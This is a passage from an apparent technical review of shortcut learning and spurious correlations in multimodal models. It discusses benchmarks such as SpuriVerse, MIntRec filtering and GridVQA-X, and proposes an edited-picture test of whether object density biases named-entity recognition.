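*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a wide range of cues. The researchers started with 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human annotators narrowed these down to 194 errors that a spurious feature might explain. For each error, an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. In one case, the feature is an umbrella, which suggests rain although the sun is shining. The researchers kept the 124 questions where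 the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in any of three models.

Ten pictures per version is a small sample for such a rule. If a model's true accuracy is 50% with and without the feature, it will still show a drop of 30 points or more by chance about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would show such a drop about 35% of the time. Some of the 124 features may therefore have no real effect.

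The researchers also tested directly whether a fix generalises, by training on some of the benchmark's correlations and testing on others. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the generated pictures that contained a misleading feature raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on original questions with unseen correlations. The test covered only about 25 questions, but a 43-point gain is very unlikely to be noise.

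However, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that models need shortcuts for some of their ordinary performance. Alternatively, the model may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer because it was usually wrong in the training examples. That would help on every misleading picture and hurt on normal ones, much like ruling out the top answer on VQA-CP.

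An edit can also change more than the researcher intended. Inpainting and re-saving a picture alter its fine pixel patterns, and Stojnić and colleagues found that many image encoders represent these traces, which can interfere with recognition. An edited picture therefore needs to be compared with one that went through the same processing but without the change being tested.

### Other datasets and missing pictures

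Testing a model on another dataset shows whether it remains useful when conditions change in ways nobody designed. As with the two Twitter datasets, though, too much changes at once to tell what caused a drop in performance.

Testing a text-only model on the same transfer makes the result easier to interpret. If the text-only model loses 9 points on the new dataset and a model that also uses pictures loses 12, about 3 points of the loss come from adding the pictures. A working fix for a visual shortcut should shrink those 3 points and leave the other 9 mostly unchanged.

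Testing a model without a picture, or with a shuffled picture taken from another post, shows whether the picture's content contributes to the score. A shuffled picture is usually the better choice, since a blank image is unusual input and can itself cause errors. Neither baseline can show that the model uses the picture properly, because a model that labels every ambiguous name as a person whenever it sees a face will also lose accuracy with shuffled pictures if faces and people's names tend to occur together in the test data.

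Mullick, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Text Takes Over*, removed the cases that a model could solve from text alone. Their task was intent detection, in which a model decides from words, voice and video whether a speaker is, for example, joking, thanking or complaining. They trained three text-only models and removed every clip that at least two classified correctly. They also dropped intents with few clips left. This removed more than 70% of the MIntRec dataset and about half of the larger MIntRec2.0.

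The table shows accuracy on MIntRec. The random subset is a control of the same size as the filtered data.

| Model | Input | All clips | Random subset | Filtered clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | text | 70.8 | 67.6 | 16.7 |
| Mistral-7B | text | 82.9 | 72.2 | 32.4 |
| SDIF | text, audio, video | 72.8 | 59.4 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | text | 60.4 | 73.1 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | text, video frames | 59.5 | 63.0 | 52.9 |

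The random subset shows that having less data explains only a small part of the drop. But the filter was bound to lower text models' scores, because it kept the clips that such models get wrong, including any with incorrect labels. The low scores of BERT and Mistral-7B are therefore weak evidence about how well those models work.

The two GPT-4o rows are more informative. On MIntRec, adding video frames lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on all clips but raised it by 8.0 points on the filtered ones. On MIntRec2.0, the frames lowered accuracy by 0.3 points before filtering and raised it by 4.5 afterwards. The video therefore had a benefit that didn't show up on the full test sets, although the filter exaggerates it by removing many clips that GPT-4o could have solved from the text. The 8.0-point gain on MIntRec is also only about nine of the 108 filtered test clips.

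The same filter would suit MNER, where many names can be recognised from the text alone. Researchers would have to filter with text models other than the ones they compare, or the comparison would be unfair to the text-only baseline.

### When a fix strengthens another shortcut

All these tests, except transfer and the missing-image baselines, require someone to identify the shortcut first. A fix tuned to that shortcut may leave others in place, and Li and colleagues argue that it often strengthens them. Training still favours easy cues when a model can no longer use the background, and the second object in the picture may be the next easiest.

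Worst-group accuracy can hide this. In the UrbanCars training images, the background matches the car 95% of the time and so does the second object, independently of each other. The worst group is usually the one in which both cues mislead. The following invented accuracies show a fix that targets only the background:

| Test group | Share of training images | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
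| Both cues match the car | 90.25% | 98% | 96% |
| Only the background misleads | 4.75% | 70% | 92% |
| Only the object misleads | 4.75% | 85% | 72% |
| Both cues mislead | 0.25% | 50% | 60% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 50% to 60% after the fix, but the model relies more on the object. Li and colleagues therefore report a separate gap for each cue. Each gap is the average accuracy across groups, weighted by their shares of the training data, minus the accuracy of the relevant group. The weighted average falls slightly, from 95.9% to 94.6%. The background gap shrinks from 25.9 to 2.6 points, but the object gap grows from 10.9 to 22.6.

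They found a similar pattern with a real shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and adding a watermark to the test pictures raised an ordinary network's accuracy on cartons by 40 points. A network trained on pictures with altered textures, to make it rely less on texture, gained 52 points. However, the watermark lowered that network's accuracy over all classes by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary one. The texture fix therefore strengthened the watermark shortcut as measured by accuracy on cartons, but weakened it as measured by accuracy over all classes.

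Stojnić and colleagues report the opposite of the Whac-A-Mole pattern. They trained an extra layer to remove traces of JPEG compression from the vectors of several well-known encoders, and this also made the vectors less sensitive to resizing and camera type. The two findings may be compatible. Compression, resizing and cameras all leave fine pixel patterns, so a layer that suppresses one kind can suppress the others. A background and a cow have little in common, so making one less useful to a model doesn't make the other less useful. Object density is probably closer to the background and cow case, because a model that stops using it could still use the presence of people or the type of event.

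### Searching for associations nobody has named

SPELUNKA, a method from Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, looks for associations without a prepared list. A captioning model describes every picture in a collection, and a language model extracts the things that the captions mention. The method then retrieves the pictures that best match a query, such as "person", and computes for each thing $e$

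$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e),$$

where $p_{\text{top}}$ is its share among the retrieved pictures and $p_{\text{all}}$ its share in the whole collection. It repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data and reports associations whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

The captioning model can make mistakes without reversing the result. If it mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, the measured difference in the feature's frequency between the retrieved pictures and all pictures is on average $(\alpha - \beta)$ times the true one. Suppose 20% of all pictures and 40% of the retrieved ones show a smile, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The captions then mention a smile in 24% and 38%, so the difference shrinks from 20 to 14 points but keeps its sign. This assumes equal error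 rates in both sets, which could fail if the captioning and retrieval models have the same associations.

When Parent and colleagues searched a collection of faces for "person", the share of pictures described as showing an Asian woman was 18.7 percentage points higher in one model's results than in the whole collection. In a second collection, the difference was 16.8 points. Of the 15 associations they could check in both collections, 14 had the same direction in each, so most seem to come from the models rather than from one set of pictures.

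The method finds associations but doesn't show which are spurious. It also tests many candidates at once, so if 200 of them had no real association, about ten would pass the confidence test by chance, although the researchers also require a minimum difference, usually 5 points. For MNER, the same comparison could list objects that are unusually common in posts where a model wrongly labels a name as a person.

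Methods that highlight the parts of an input behind a decision might be a quicker way to find shortcuts. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on models with a known shortcut. The data consisted of generated grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. In one training set, every red square was where the question specified, so a model could ignore position and count them all. A model trained on this set scored 100% on similar data but 49% on grids with red squares elsewhere. It still scored 100% on questions that didn't involve position.

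The highlighting methods mostly failed to distinguish this model from one with the same architecture that had learned to use positions. One of them, MultiViz, placed about 44% of its weight on the relevant shapes for both models. Another, MultiSHAP, placed more weight on them for the shortcut model (69%) than for the other (62%). A convincing heat map is therefore poor evidence that a fix has worked. The generator can also vary how full the grid is, which would make it convenient for trying out a density test before moving to photographs.

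### A test for object density

A test on real posts should begin with edited pictures, because this stage needs no new training:

1. Choose posts in which the text leaves a name's type ambiguous, and keep the text fixed.
2. Add neutral objects that the text doesn't mention, such as bottles, or remove them from crowded pictures. Leave people, signs and logos alone.
3. Make a control version by editing an area of the same size without changing the number of objects, for example by replacing one patch of wall with another.
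4. Save all versions with the same dimensions and compression, and run an object detector to confirm that the count changed as intended.
5. Label the names in every version and count how many labels change.

Suppose adding objects changes 60 of 1,000 labels, the control edit changes 35, and 15 names are in both groups. The number of objects then accounts for a difference of 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.1. If some posts contain several names, the interval should come from resampling whole posts, because names that share a picture aren't independent.

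What the names change to also matters. If 50 of the 60 names change to "person", a density shortcut is a more likely explanation than general difficulty.

The second stage trains new models with density tied to opposite types of name. Each text gets a sparse and a crowded version of its picture, and the training sets differ only in which version they use:

| Training set | Persons' names with a crowded picture | Place names with a crowded picture |
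|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 90% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

The test set contains both versions of every picture for both types of name. Learning to invert the link worked on VQA-CP, but here a model that did so would gain on half of the cases and lose on the other half. The shortcut effect is again half the difference between models A and B in how far the extra objects shift names towards "person". Set C shows the objects' effect when training contained no link.

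On each set, researchers would train three versions of the system: one without the hard-sample loss, one that applies it to the four densest posts in a batch, and one that applies it with the same weight to four posts chosen at random. The random version separates the effect of density from that of extra training. With three sets, three versions and five random seeds, the design needs 45 training runs. The researchers should fix the number of mined posts and all other settings on separate validation data before looking at the test results.

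Suppose the shortcut effect averages 12 points without the extra loss, 11 with random posts and 5 with dense posts. Suppose also that, across five runs, the effect is 7, 4, 8, 5 and 6 points smaller with dense posts than with random ones. The average difference is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 to 8.0, which would be good evidence that selecting by density weakens the shortcut. If the interval included zero, any improvement over the version without the loss could come from the extra training alone.

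The real benefit may be smaller because most of the mined posts in sets A and B would follow the link the method is supposed to weaken.

The researchers should also test the model before and after the fix on pictures with people added or removed. A much larger effect after the fix would suggest that the model had exchanged one shortcut for another. They should then compare the three versions and a text-only model on unedited posts from a different source, because photographs with bottles pasted in still differ greatly from the crowded pictures that people post.
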